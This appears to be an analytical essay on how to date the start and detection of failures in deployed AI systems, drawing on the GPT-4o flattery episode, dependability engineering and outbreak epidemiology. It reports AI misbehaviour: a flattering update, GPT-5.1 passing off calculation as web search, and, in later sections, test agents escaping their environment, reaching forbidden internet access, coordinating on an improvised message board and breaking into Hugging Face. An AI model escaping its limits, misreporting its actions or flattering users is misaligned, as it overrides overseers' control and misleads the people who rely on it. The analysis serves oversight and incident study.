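# Defining when a deployed AI failure is detected

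## What detection latency measures and which claim depends on it

Detection latency is the time between the start of a failure in a deployed AI system and its detection. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the language model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users in ways OpenAI had not intended. The latency is three days if detection is dated to Sunday 27 April, by which time OpenAI could see the problem, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It is eight days if detection is dated to 2 May, when OpenAI published that account.

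Both figures are correct. They come from the same subtraction with different dates put into it:

detection latency = date of the end event − date of the start event

The subtraction applies to one failure at a time, where "failure" means a recurring kind of wrong behaviour (a failure mode), such as a habit of flattery, rather than a single flattering answer. "A latency of eight days" is ambiguous unless the two events are named. Eight days may be quick for the time between an update and the developer's full public explanation, but it is probably slow for the time between a user's complaint and when anyone at the company reads it.

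### The claim that gradual release brings failures to light early

The choice of dates matters because a well-known argument about AI safety depends on it. Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems in successive steps, so that real use reveals problems while they are still small enough to correct. OpenAI has defended this practice for years. In February 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* called for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration" in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It proposed deploying weaker versions first to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* explained why testing before release was not enough. It said "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" because the company cannot predict all the ways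 in which people will use or abuse its technology.

The later statements are bolder. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Reflections* in January 2025 that gradual release is "the best way to make an AI system safe". That March, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* said that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", a claim that people on both sides have argued over since. OpenAI limits the claim to what it calls a continuous world, where AI improves step by step and developers learn from each system how to handle the next. If AGI arrived in a sudden jump instead, OpenAI concedes, the safety lessons would come from treating today's systems with more caution than their power seems to call for, as it did with its early model GPT-2. By the end of 2025, Altman was calling iterative deployment "the industry standard" in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025). In the newest statement,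 *Our principles*, from April 2026, Altman (2026) wrote that OpenAI will not get everything right, "but we will learn quickly and course-correct". He added that the company does not intend iterative deployment to be its only safety strategy.

"Learn quickly and course-correct" claims both that failures surface early once people use the system and that the developer then corrects them. The first can be true without the second, as ChatGPT's factual errors show. OpenAI knew about these errors and told new users that the chatbot might be inaccurate, but had difficulty correcting them. In April 2023, the company could report only that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content, and that much work remained. Detection latency is relevant to whether failures surface early, but not to whether they are corrected. Nor is it relevant to another benefit that OpenAI often mentions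 alongside these, that gradual release gives society time to adapt, since that could be true even if every failure took years to find.

Sceptics have mostly questioned the same part of the argument. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth observed that people in most technical fields try a design, see what goes wrong and try again until it works. He grants that if we can see the problems with AI and iterate on them, we can probably fix them. But he worries about the worlds in which that loop breaks, since he thinks those are generally the worlds in which AI kills us. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the March 2025 post for a different reason. Fortune (2025) reported his view that it tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If Brundage has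 read the post correctly, latency matters a good deal, because much of the evidence of danger would have to come from failures already detected in use. Wentworth's objection is harder to settle with measured latencies, because a failure that nobody has noticed has no detection date and therefore no latency to measure.

### One timeline, six events

None of OpenAI's statements attaches a date to "early", "rapid" or "quickly". To test the claim, one has to specify which events start and end the measured period. The table lists the six obvious candidates in the order that seems most natural, with day numbers for an invented failure.

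| Event | What happens | Day (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | The defect enters the deployed system, by release or by update | 0 |
| First occurrence | The system shows the wrong behaviour to someone for the first time, noticed or not | 2 |
| First complaint | A user sends the first message, public or private, that describes the failure | 5 |
| Recognition | The developer concludes internally that the failure is real and belongs to its system | 20 |
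| Public report | The first account appears that an outsider can find and date | 30 |
| Acknowledgement | The developer states in public for the first time that the failure exists | 45 |

Latency can be measured from either introduction or first occurrence to any of the other four events, so this one failure has eight possible latencies. The shortest, from first occurrence to first complaint, is three days. The longest, from introduction to acknowledgement, is forty-five days. Both figures rest on accurate dates, but a defender of iterative deployment can cite the first to argue that real use worked as intended because a user noticed the failure within a week, while a critic can cite the second to argue that the public used a defective product for six weeks before its maker admitted anything.

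Each can also defend the choice. The defender can argue that use cannot reveal a fault before the fault appears, so the clock should start at first occurrence. The critic can reply that an unread complaint has not revealed the fault to anyone who could act on it. Both positions are reasonable, but they address different questions, so more data on the invented failure would not decide between them. It helps if both name their events before they look at the figures.

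Calling a detection "early" requires a standard of comparison as well as two dates, and OpenAI's own argument suggests one. If developers are to learn from each system how to handle the next, they have to detect its failures before they release the next one. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. At that pace even the critic's forty-five days would count as early, though not by a wide margin, and a failure that took a year to detect would be found too late for several rounds of updates. "Early" could also mean early in the history of AI, while systems are weak and mistakes do little harm. *Planning for AGI and beyond* leans toward this looser reading when it describes deploying less powerful versions first. On that reading, a failure could go undetected for two years and still be found early. A defender who wants this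 reading should say so, because it gives up most of the claim to "rapid learning".

The timeline also breaks a long latency into stretches that have different causes. The time from a defect's introduction to its first occurrence depends on how many people use the system and how rare the trigger is. The time from occurrence to complaint depends on whether users can tell that an answer is wrong and whether they bother to report it. The time from complaint to recognition depends on how the developer handles feedback, and the time from recognition to acknowledgement depends on its willingness to speak. The stretches before recognition matter most for judging whether real use reveals problems, since a long silence after recognition is evidence about the developer's candour.

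For a product as widely used as ChatGPT, almost all of the detection latency of a rare failure probably falls between its first occurrence and the moment someone notices it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Suppose each user had one conversation a week and a failure occurred once in ten million conversations. It would occur about fifty times a week, or once every three and a half hours, so it would probably first occur on the day it was introduced. Yet a developer that examined a random million of that week's conversations would have only about a one-in-ten chance of finding it.

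The events in the table do not always happen in that order, and some never happen. A complaint posted on a public forum is both a first complaint and a public report. A developer may recognise a failure from its own records without receiving a complaint, or repair a fault quietly and never acknowledge it. Acknowledgement can also come before recognition. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025) dates Altman's first public agreement with a user who complained of GPT-4o's flattery to 25 April, two days before the Sunday that OpenAI names. However, "by Sunday" gives only the latest date for the company's internal conclusion, so recognition may still have come first.

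### What counts as deployed

A failure has a detection latency only if it reaches a deployed system. A system is deployed when people use it for their own purposes, whether they are customers, outside programmers who build the model into their products, or the developer's own staff. OpenAI also counts staff use as deployment. Its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used 120,000 records of employees' work with agents running on GPT-5.4 to simulate the "internal deployment" of coding agents based on its successor, GPT-5.5.

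Tests that reach no users are not deployment. When OpenAI replays old conversations through an unreleased model, no user receives the new answers, so a failure it catches and removes at that stage has no detection latency. An A/B test is harder to classify, because the developer gives a candidate model to a small share of its users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The developer is testing, but the users are doing ordinary tasks, so this is deployment on a small scale. OpenAI ran an A/B test on the flattering GPT-4o before the launch, which means the defect had reached some people before 24 April. OpenAI does not date the test in its account, so the three-day and eight-day figures are both measured from the general rollout. The latency for the first users who encountered the flattery was longer by an unknown amount.

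"System" here means the model together with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), its memory of earlier conversations and its tools, since a defect can enter through any of these. OpenAI's first remedy for the flattery was a change to the system prompt, a day before it began to restore the older model.

### Three origins of failures

Some failures, such as ChatGPT's factual errors, are present from release rather than introduced by a later change. A language model predicts the next words of a text, and OpenAI explained in 2023 that the most likely words are sometimes false.

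Other failures begin with an update to a system that people already use, as GPT-4o's flattery did. Whether a change counts as an update or a release depends on what one takes the system to be. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.1 used a browser tool to do arithmetic and presented this as a web search, which the company calls calculator hacking. The failure was present from release if the system is GPT-5.1, but it came with an update if the system is ChatGPT, which had run on other models before. This choice changes which group the failure belongs to, but not the date it was introduced.

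The remaining defects cause failures only when people use the system in new ways. OpenAI remarked in May 2025 that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much a year before. A model that tends to agree with the user does little harm when the question is about the wording of an email, but the same model may do a great deal when the question is whether to stop taking a medicine. Until somebody asks the kind of question that triggers it, such a defect is a latent fault, meaning that it is present in the system but has not yet produced wrong behaviour. OpenAI notes in its work on simulated deployment that new tools, product changes and events in the world can all shift what people ask, which makes past traffic a poor guide to the questions a system will receive. These failures may first occur months or years after the defect is introduced, so the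 choice of start date can affect the measured latency more than anything else.

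## When does a failure begin?

A hypothetical travel assistant, built on a language model, books flights for 1 March when customers ask for 29 February. The company installs the faulty version on 3 March 2025 and opens it to customers a week later. The first customer to ask for a 29 February flight does so on 14 June 2027, for travel the following year. On 29 February 2028 she goes to the airport and learns that her seat is for the next day. She complains, and the company finds the fault that afternoon.

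The detection date is clear in this case, but the latency could be anything from zero days to three years, depending on which of four events counts as the start of the failure.

| Start event | What happens | Date | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | The defect enters the deployed system | 3 March 2025 | 1,093 days |
| First exposure | A user first gets access to the version with the defect | 10 March 2025 | 1,086 days |
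| First occurrence | The system shows the wrong behaviour to someone for the first time | 14 June 2027 | 260 days |
| First harm | The wrong behaviour first leaves someone worse off | 29 February 2028 | 0 days |

Introduction and first exposure usually happen close together. They happen further apart when a developer installs a change but leaves it switched off, as the travel company did. In a gradual rollout, some users are exposed before others, so anyone who dates a failure from exposure should say whose exposure they mean. For example, some users were exposed to GPT-4o's flattery in the A/B test, before the general rollout on 24 April.

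First harm is usually the latest of the four and the hardest to date. The traveller's harm arguably began in June 2027, when she paid for a ticket she could not use. Harm can also come so long after the behaviour that nobody connects the two, as when someone takes a chatbot's flattering advice to quit a job and regrets it a year later. A worse problem for testing iterative deployment is that if the developer repairs a failure before anyone suffers, there is no first harm and so no latency to report. A data set built on this start date would leave out the cases in which gradual release worked best.

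### How a fault lies dormant

Engineers have terms for the two years in which the travel assistant was defective but had not yet booked a wrong flight. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault is active when it produces an error and dormant otherwise.

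In the travel assistant, the fault is whatever turns 29 February into 1 March. The error is the wrong date in the half-finished booking, and the failure occurs when the customer receives the wrong ticket. A request for a leap-day flight activates the dormant fault, and Avižienis and colleagues call such an input the activation pattern. Most internal faults alternate between dormant and active, and this one goes dormant again as soon as the booking is complete.

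An error does not always become a failure. A later step may overwrite the wrong date, or the system may never use it. So a latent fault may be dormant, or it may be active and producing errors that never reach a user. The term "latent" can be confusing because Avižienis and colleagues use it only for errors that are present but undetected.

A software fault can stay dormant for a long time. Avižienis and colleagues observe that most development faults left in large, complex software are "elusive", meaning they become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests that are very hard to reproduce. Language models add a further difficulty because their output is usually partly random, so the same question can produce a failure on one attempt and a correct answer on the next.

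The words "adjudged or hypothesized" matter for dating because a developer cannot say when a fault entered the system until it has decided what the fault is. Suppose the travel company's engineers later traced the mistake to a language model that the assistant had used since November 2024. The fault's introduction date would move back four months, although nothing about the booking had changed. Once the developer has settled on a cause, though, its release records usually give an exact date. The meaning of first occurrence is clear, but hardly anyone can observe it.

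### Why the first occurrence goes unseen

A little arithmetic shows how soon a first occurrence is likely to come. Suppose a failure has probability *p* on each request and the system serves *N* requests a day. On average it takes 1/*p* requests to produce one failure, so

expected wait for the first occurrence = 1/(*pN*) days

The expected wait for a failure that happens once in a million requests is about 14 minutes on a system that handles 100 million requests a day and 100 days on one that handles 10,000.

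These are averages, and individual cases vary widely. On the smaller system, the failure has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of occurring within five days of exposure, and the same chance of taking more than 300 days. Two companies could release identical systems on the same day, with the same traffic, and see the failure first occur most of a year apart by chance alone.

The formula assumes that requests are independent, meaning each has the same probability of failure whatever happened on the others. Statisticians often assume this because the mathematics is much harder without it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption in the basic version of its method for deciding when a developer has tested a system enough to release it. The paper leaves swarms of interacting agents, which may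 depend on one another's outputs, to future work.

Real requests often come in clusters. Suppose that failures arrive in bursts of fifty because people share a prompt that triggers them. If the average rate is unchanged, the expected wait for the first burst is fifty times longer, or twelve hours on the large system and almost fourteen years on the small one. The formula does not apply to the leap-day fault at all, because no one could have triggered it before airlines began to sell seats for that day, however many customers the travel company had.

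Even when a failure first occurs within minutes of deployment, the first complaint may come much later. After detection, the developer can search its records for earlier instances, but the failure may have begun before the earliest one it finds. If the developer keeps records for only thirty days, a failure that began two years ago will appear to be at most thirty days old.

A developer can often do better by estimating the date of first occurrence. If it finds that a failure occurs about a hundred times a day, and neither the system nor its use has changed, the failure almost certainly first occurred within an hour of general exposure. For a heavily used system, the developer can therefore use the exposure date as the date of first occurrence with very little error. For a small system, the exposure date may be months too early, and any error makes the latency look longer.

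### Failures with no first instance

The calculation so far applies to behaviour that is either present or absent, such as booking the wrong day, but it does not work for flattery. ChatGPT presumably flattered some users long before April 2025, and a search for its first flattering answer would lead back to its release or earlier. OpenAI had to detect that month that flattery had become more common or more extreme.

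Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a single service failure from a dependability failure, which occurs when a system suffers service failures "more frequently or more severely than acceptable". A dependability failure begins on the date when the rate of service failures crosses a threshold that someone has to choose, rather than at a first instance.

The choice of threshold matters most when the failure rate rises gradually. Suppose a chatbot flatters its users in 2% of answers, and the rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a week as people bring it more personal questions. The failure begins after two and a half weeks if the threshold is 2.5%, but after ten weeks if it is 4%. A developer that notices the problem after eleven weeks can therefore report a latency of either one week or eight and a half.

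A sudden rise is much easier to date. If an update lifts the rate from 2% to 5% overnight, the failure begins on the day of the update under both thresholds. Under a threshold of 6%, the rise would not count as a failure, so whether the case enters the data still depends on the threshold.

The measured failure rate also varies by chance. If the developer checks a random thousand answers a day and the true rate stays at 2%, the measured rate will still be above 2.5% on about one day in nine. An analyst who dated the start of a failure to the first such day would often pick a date before anything had changed. Waiting for several high days in a row avoids most of these errors.

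In conventional engineering, the customer and the builder are supposed to agree on an acceptable failure rate in a written specification before the system goes into use, but that rate can still change. Avižienis and colleagues give the example of a planned American air traffic control system. Its original specification allowed three seconds of complete outage a year, and a new contract in 1994 allowed five minutes. A year with one minute of outage would have been a dependability failure under the old limit but acceptable under the new one.

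Conversational AI is harder to specify, because it is difficult to write down how much agreement is too much. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise an event as a failure only afterwards, through its consequences. This describes excessive flattery well. But a developer that picks its threshold afterwards already knows which choice will make the detection latency look short, so publishing the threshold before the rate of flattery changes would be more convincing.

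The start of a failure is also hard to define when the failure consists of wrong answers, because every language model gives some. Under a fixed limit, such as one wrong answer in a hundred, the failure may begin at release. If the limit is instead the previous model's error rate, a new model that is wrong less often has no failure to detect, however often it misleads people.

### How public health dates an outbreak

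Epidemiologists have had to write rules for when an outbreak begins, because influenza and dengue never quite go away in many countries, while a single case of Ebola is an emergency. The best-developed rules are those of the 7-1-7 target, which dates from 2021. The target calls for countries to detect every suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence and notify public health authorities within one more day. They then have seven days to complete a set of early responses, such as laboratory confirmation and treatment of patients.

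*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) defines emergence separately for each of three kinds of event. Each has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Kind of event | Date of emergence | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Endemic disease, which is always present at some level | The day cases rise above the usual rate by an amount set in advance | A raised rate of flattery |
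| Non-endemic disease | The day the first known patient, or an earlier linked one, first has symptoms | The first occurrence of a new failure |
| Other events, such as a chemical poisoning | The day the event first meets the country's criteria for reporting | The day a problem first meets a developer's criteria for an incident |

The end of the interval is the same for all three: the day on which anyone first records the event in any system.

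The rule for non-endemic diseases starts the clock at symptoms rather than infection, much as a clock that starts at first occurrence ignores the time a fault lay dormant. *Evaluation of response to a cholera outbreak in January 2024* (Ssemanda, Kibwika and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of fourteen who left a refugee settlement in South Sudan on 17 January 2024 and reached the Ugandan border on the 21st. Thirteen of them fell ill about three hours after arriving. Health workers suspected cholera and filled in a case form the same day. The family had most likely caught the disease the day they left, so a clock started at infection would have shown four days to detection.

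Ssemanda and colleagues recorded a detection time of one day, although symptoms and detection fell on the same date. Officials in Thailand would have recorded zero, because they use zero for anything under a day. The difference is harmless for a seven-day target, but it would matter in a comparison of the two countries' medians.

Bochner and colleagues tested the target on 41 public health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. The median time from emergence to detection was 6 days, and the slowest took 157 days. Just over half (22) met the seven-day target for detection, and 11 met all three parts of 7-1-7. Detection time varied widely by type of disease, with a median of one day for outbreaks from food or water, 16 days for vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles, and 38 days for diseases spread by insects and other carriers, such as dengue.

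Those differences probably reflect, in part, how well doctors spot each disease, since low awareness among health workers was the most common obstacle to detection. Some of the gap may also come from the rules that set the emergence date, but Bochner and colleagues break down the results by disease, not by rule. The countries also chose which events to include, based on the risks they face and the data they had, and only five events involved diseases spread by insects or other carriers.

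Thailand applied the rules on a much larger scale. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,435 events from January 2024 to June 2025. Of these, 1,299 (91%) had both an emergence date and a detection date recorded. Among those 1,299 events, the median detection time was zero days, and 85% met the seven-day target.

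The officials who entered the dates were less sure of them than these figures suggest. Some told interviewers they did not know exactly what "emergence date" and "detection date" meant. One asked which date to use when a patient falls ill on one day and comes to hospital on another. Others could not tell from the manual whether an event counted as endemic. No single source contained the dates, so staff pieced them together from several kinds of report and telephoned local teams for what was missing. One interviewee thought the method unsuitable for drownings because often nobody witnesses them, and the question of detection may have no answer.

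The median of zero may mean that Thailand detects some outbreaks very quickly. All twelve events in religious settings met the seven-day target, and most were respiratory infections such as influenza and Covid-19, which doctors expect and can confirm with cheap rapid tests.

But the dating rules can also produce a delay of zero when detection was not fast. An official who records the hospital visit as both the emergence and the detection will get zero, however long the patient was ill at home. The interviews suggest that some officials may have done this, but not how many. For endemic diseases, the rule dates emergence to the day cases rose above the usual level, which officials find by counting recorded cases. If the case that takes the count above that level is also the first record of the outbreak, the delay will be zero even when officials apply the rule correctly.

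The results give some support to this second explanation. Thailand's slowest large group was dangerous and emerging diseases, with a median of five days, even though the authorities are most alert for these diseases. The group includes Ebola and Middle East respiratory syndrome, for which the clock would normally start at a patient's first symptoms. Diseases spread by insects and other carriers had a median of zero days in Thailand, compared with 38 days in the five countries. Better surveillance could explain some of that difference, and so could the selection of events, since the five countries chose a few serious ones while Thailand included every event that met its criteria. Surveillance alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

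The hotel figures are another reason for caution. The median detection time for hotel events was also zero days, yet 13 of the 29 events with usable dates took more than a week to detect. Watakulsin and colleagues attribute the delays mostly to Legionnaires' disease, a pneumonia that doctors tend to test for only after ruling out more common infections. A median of zero means only that at least half the events in a group have the same date in both columns. To find out how much of this reflects fast detection, someone would have to redate every event from the first patient's symptoms and see how far the median moved.

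Suppose an AI developer dates the start of a rise in flattery to the day its own monitoring shows the rate above a threshold, and dates detection to the day the monitoring records this. Without any dishonesty, it will always report a latency of zero, even if users have complained for a month. The start date for failures of this kind has to come from something other than the instrument that detects them, such as the date of the update that caused them or a later analysis of stored conversations.

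### When two incidents are one failure

Thailand's records of drug-resistant tuberculosis raise another question about the start date. Officials counted the disease as detected on the day a patient tested positive for tuberculosis, although the laboratory culture that reveals the resistance takes another three to twelve weeks. Detection was quick if ordinary and drug-resistant tuberculosis are the same event, but if they are separate events, nobody had detected the drug-resistant one by the recorded date.

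When an AI failure began depends on how the failure is defined. A chatbot might praise a hopeless business plan on Monday and support a user's decision to stop taking medicine on Tuesday. If both are instances of flattery, the failure began on Monday or long before, but if the bad medical advice is a separate failure, it began on Tuesday.

Li and colleagues need a rule for when a failure counts as new, because their method estimates the chance that the next piece of work will contain a failure the developer has not seen before. They let developers choose the rule, but one of their suggestions is especially useful for dating failures. It counts a failure as new if the fixes already in place would not deal with it. By this test, two incidents belong to the same failure mode when the same mitigation would prevent or catch both.

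Li and colleagues applied the idea to records of real people working with AI coding agents. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, describe the main failure in each session, and told it to treat incidents as one failure mode if the same concrete mitigation would detect or prevent them. Software then grouped similar descriptions into 538 failure modes. As a check, they had the model do the final grouping itself by the same criterion, which produced 451.

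One count was 16% lower than the other, although both used the same sessions and the same principle. Only 738 of the sessions in the analysis contained a failure, so at least 338 of the 538 modes appeared in just one session. For these modes, the data cannot show how long it would have taken for the failure to recur. A looser grouping would probably merge many of them with other modes, and the date of first occurrence for each merged mode would then be the date of its earliest session.

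Broadening a failure mode can move its start earlier but never later, because the mode begins with the earliest incident it includes. For the system with 10,000 requests a day, the waiting-time formula gives an expected wait of 100 days for a failure with a one-in-a-million probability per request. If an analyst combines twenty such failures into one broad mode, and no request triggers two of them, the probabilities add up and the expected wait falls to five days.

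If the detection date stays fixed, a broader failure mode can only lengthen the latency. But the detection date may also move earlier, since a complaint about any failure the mode includes now counts. It is a mistake to use a broad definition to date the start and a narrower one to date the detection. For example, someone who dates the start of ChatGPT's flattery to ChatGPT's release in 2022 and its detection to April 2025 has measured the start of a broad failure and the detection of a narrower one.

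Restoring the older GPT-4o removed the flattery added by the April update, but presumably not the flattery the older model already showed. Under the same-mitigation test, the April increase was therefore a failure of its own, and its clock starts with the update. The earlier flattery needs a different remedy and a separate, much longer clock.

The test still leaves room for judgement, because some mitigations are very broad. Switching a system off would prevent all its failures, which is presumably why the instructions to the model specified a "concrete" mitigation. Grouping incidents by cause can also give different results from grouping them by remedy. Avižienis and colleagues point out that independent faults sometimes lead to similar errors. A filter on the system's output might catch all of these errors, which would make them one failure, but they would count as several if each fault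 were repaired separately.

Also, no one can apply the test with confidence until a mitigation exists. A company might first fix the travel assistant with a special rule for 29 February, then discover that the assistant also mishandles the days when clocks change, and replace its whole calendar tool. If the new tool prevents both mistakes, they now count as a single failure. That failure might have first occurred as early as 30 March 2025, the first clock change in Europe after the release, and the latency from first occurrence would rise from 260 days to almost three years.

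## When has a failure been detected?

The end of the travel assistant's failure was easy to date because the customer complained and the company found the fault on the same afternoon. These events are usually further apart. A user may complain weeks before the developer reads the complaint, and the developer may know about a failure for months before disclosing it.

The internal signal can also count as the detection, as can the first complaint, recognition, the public report and the acknowledgement. It is the developer's first internal record, such as an automatic alert or an engineer's remark, that later turns out to have come from the failure.

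| End event | Who knows about the failure | Who can date the event | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First complaint | One user | Anyone, if the user posted it publicly; otherwise only the recipient | Too early |
| Internal signal | Possibly nobody, since the record may mean nothing to those who see it | Only the developer | Too early |
| Recognition | People at the developer who can correct the failure | Only the developer | Either way, because the developer reconstructs the date afterwards |
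| Public report | Whoever reads it | Anyone who finds it | Either way, because it may come before or after the developer knows |
| Acknowledgement | The public | Anyone | Too late |

The errors in the last column are measured from the moment when someone who can correct the failure learns about it. OpenAI's promise to "learn quickly and course-correct" implies this standard, since nobody can correct a failure they don't know about. The date of recognition fits this standard best, but outsiders rarely know that date and have to use one of the others.

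### How long the first complaint takes

Let *c* be the chance that a single occurrence of a failure draws a complaint. The average number of failures a day is again *pN*, the chance of failure per request times the daily requests, so users send *pNc* complaints a day. Therefore

expected wait for the first complaint = 1/(*pNc*) days

On the system with 100 million requests a day, a once-in-a-million failure usually first occurs within minutes. But if one occurrence in 10,000 draws a complaint, the expected wait for the first complaint is 100 days. On a system with 10,000 requests a day, that wait would be about 2,700 years.

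*c* is one in 10,000 if one user in a hundred notices the failure and one in a hundred of those reports it. A developer can estimate *c* for a known failure by counting its occurrences in stored conversations and comparing that count with the number of complaints. The estimate will probably be too high for failures in general, because failures that nobody notices are also the least likely to be known.

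Releasing a system to fewer users does not by itself reduce the number of people who encounter a failure before somebody complains. Under the formula, it takes 1/*c* occurrences on average to produce one complaint, however many people use the system. In the example, that is 10,000 failures. If the developer releases the system to a tenth as many users, the expected wait rises to 1,000 days, but the average number of failures before the first complaint is still 10,000.

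Early users who are good at spotting failures help a great deal. If the first tenth of users are testers who report one in a hundred of the failures they encounter, the first complaint comes after ten days and about a hundred failures. For failures detected through complaints, the choice of early users therefore matters more than their number.

The formula also assumes that users complain immediately, but the leap-day customer complained 260 days after she received the wrong ticket. For failures like hers, the time until the complaint must be added to the wait the formula gives.

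Finally, a complaint may not reach the model's maker. Many people use a language model through another firm's product and complain to that firm. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 people who build software on ready-made AI models and surveyed 86. Most knew well that AI components can fail, but some took much more thorough precautions than others, and one difficulty they faced was a lack of good monitoring methods. If such firms pass on one complaint in ten, the model's maker in the example will wait 1,000 days for its first complaint, while the firms together receive theirs after 100. Anyone reporting a latency to first complaint should therefore specify who received the complaint.

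### Does a complaint count if nobody understands it?

A developer could object that the first complaint counts as a detection only in hindsight. Someone who already knows about the failure can pick the message out of the archive, but on the day it arrived it looked like all the others. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could not easily tell early complaints about Claude from the usual variation in feedback.

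Suppose a developer normally receives 100 complaints a day about wrong dates, nearly all due to users' mistakes, and a new fault adds five a day. The first complaint caused by the fault arrives after about five hours on average. But the daily total varies by chance by about ten (one standard deviation), so a day with 105 complaints looks ordinary.

The developer can do better by adding up complaints over many days. After *T* days, the fault has produced about 5*T* extra complaints, while the standard deviation of the total is only 10√*T*. If the developer sets an alarm at three standard deviations above the normal total, it will go off after about 36 days, when 5*T* equals 30√*T*. The same failure has a latency of five hours or 36 days, depending on what counts as detection, even though the developer read every message and followed a sensible rule.

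The objection is a fair defence of the developer, but the earlier date is still useful. The first complaint shows when the information became available, and better handling of complaints could save at most the time between then and the alarm. An engineer who received 105 complaints a day could try to reproduce every one and might find the fault in the first week, but this would be impractical without automation at 100,000 a day.

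An analyst who searches afterwards for the first complaint about a failure may choose an unrelated one, because among thousands of old complaints about dates, a few will resemble the new failure by coincidence. If an update introduced the fault, the analyst can discard complaints from before the update, but there is no such check if the fault was present from release.

### Signals and recognition inside the developer

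Internal signals raise the same problem of hindsight. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents were not a released product, so this failure has no detection latency in the strict sense, but it is a useful example because OpenAI has published an unusually detailed record of the incident's dates.

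The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's August technical report. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had already alerted staff to suspicious activity on the research network. They traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that someone or something had taken control of an internal software store, and OpenAI took the store offline. An alert on 19 July started an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible for the break-in. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

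The alerts of 27 June and 5 July came before the break-in, so they can only be detections of a broader failure, in which agents escaped the limits of their test environment. That failure also started earlier. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the software store to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access around the same time. The detection latency for the broader failure is therefore close to zero if the team's observation counts as detection, but about eight weeks if detection is dated to 20 July.

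The May observation also shows that one part of a company may know something that another part does not. The same team had seen an agent using an improvised message board that the agents used to share information. Yet in early July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the board. Determining when a company recognized a failure therefore requires deciding whose knowledge counts. A reasonable choice is the first person to know who has the authority to stop or change the system, since a junior employee's suspicion may lead nowhere.

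A developer must also recognise both that the failure is real and that it came from its own system, and it may reach these conclusions at different times. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face's public disclosure on 16 July. By its own account, it contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data, though *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July. OpenAI knew about the attack for at least three days before it realised that the attackers were probably its own agents.

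Epidemiologists often have a clearer marker of when an outbreak was recognized, because laboratory results are dated. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) reconstructs the start of an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The first known patient fell ill on 24 April. The first warning from the community came on 5 May and the official alert on 8 May. A laboratory found an ebolavirus in eight of 13 samples on 14 May, and the government declared an outbreak the next day.

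The laboratory result came 20 days after the first symptoms. Under the 7-1-7 rule, which counts the first record in any system, detection took at most 14 days. The figures differ because they use different end events, but neither requires asking an official when he or she became convinced. The closest equivalent for an AI developer may be the first time an engineer reproduces the failure on purpose, which also leaves a dated record.

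Without such a record, the developer has to reconstruct when it recognized the failure. It has a reason to choose an early date, which makes its monitoring look good, and a reason to choose a late one, which makes its silence before the acknowledgement look shorter. Even an honest developer may be unable to find the first signal. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the European Commission's concern that records of the lead-up to an incident are often scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a company becomes aware of the incident.

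### The first public report depends on where one looks

An outsider can date the first public report without the developer's help, but has to find it first. Outbreak researchers deal with this by searching many sources and taking the earliest date. Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, applied this rule to 347 outbreaks. They dated public communication to the earliest of eight kinds of event, including a World Health Organization report, a local doctor's announcement and an entry in any of three outbreak-tracking services. For discovery, they used a longer list that also included hospital visits and laboratory results. The median time from the start of an outbreak was 20 days to discovery and 32 days to public communication.

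Under this rule, an extra source can make the end date earlier but never later. Suppose a trade website reports a chatbot's failure on day 32 and a newspaper reports it on day 40. The latency is 32 days. If a researcher then also searches a user forum and finds a post from day 12, the latency falls to 12 days, although nothing about the failure or its detection has changed.

Checking more sources can make the date of the first report much earlier. Suppose each source takes 60 days on average to carry its first report, with the same chance of doing so each day, independently of the others. The first report will then appear after an average of 20 days with three sources and ten days with six. Real sources copy from one another, which makes the effect smaller.

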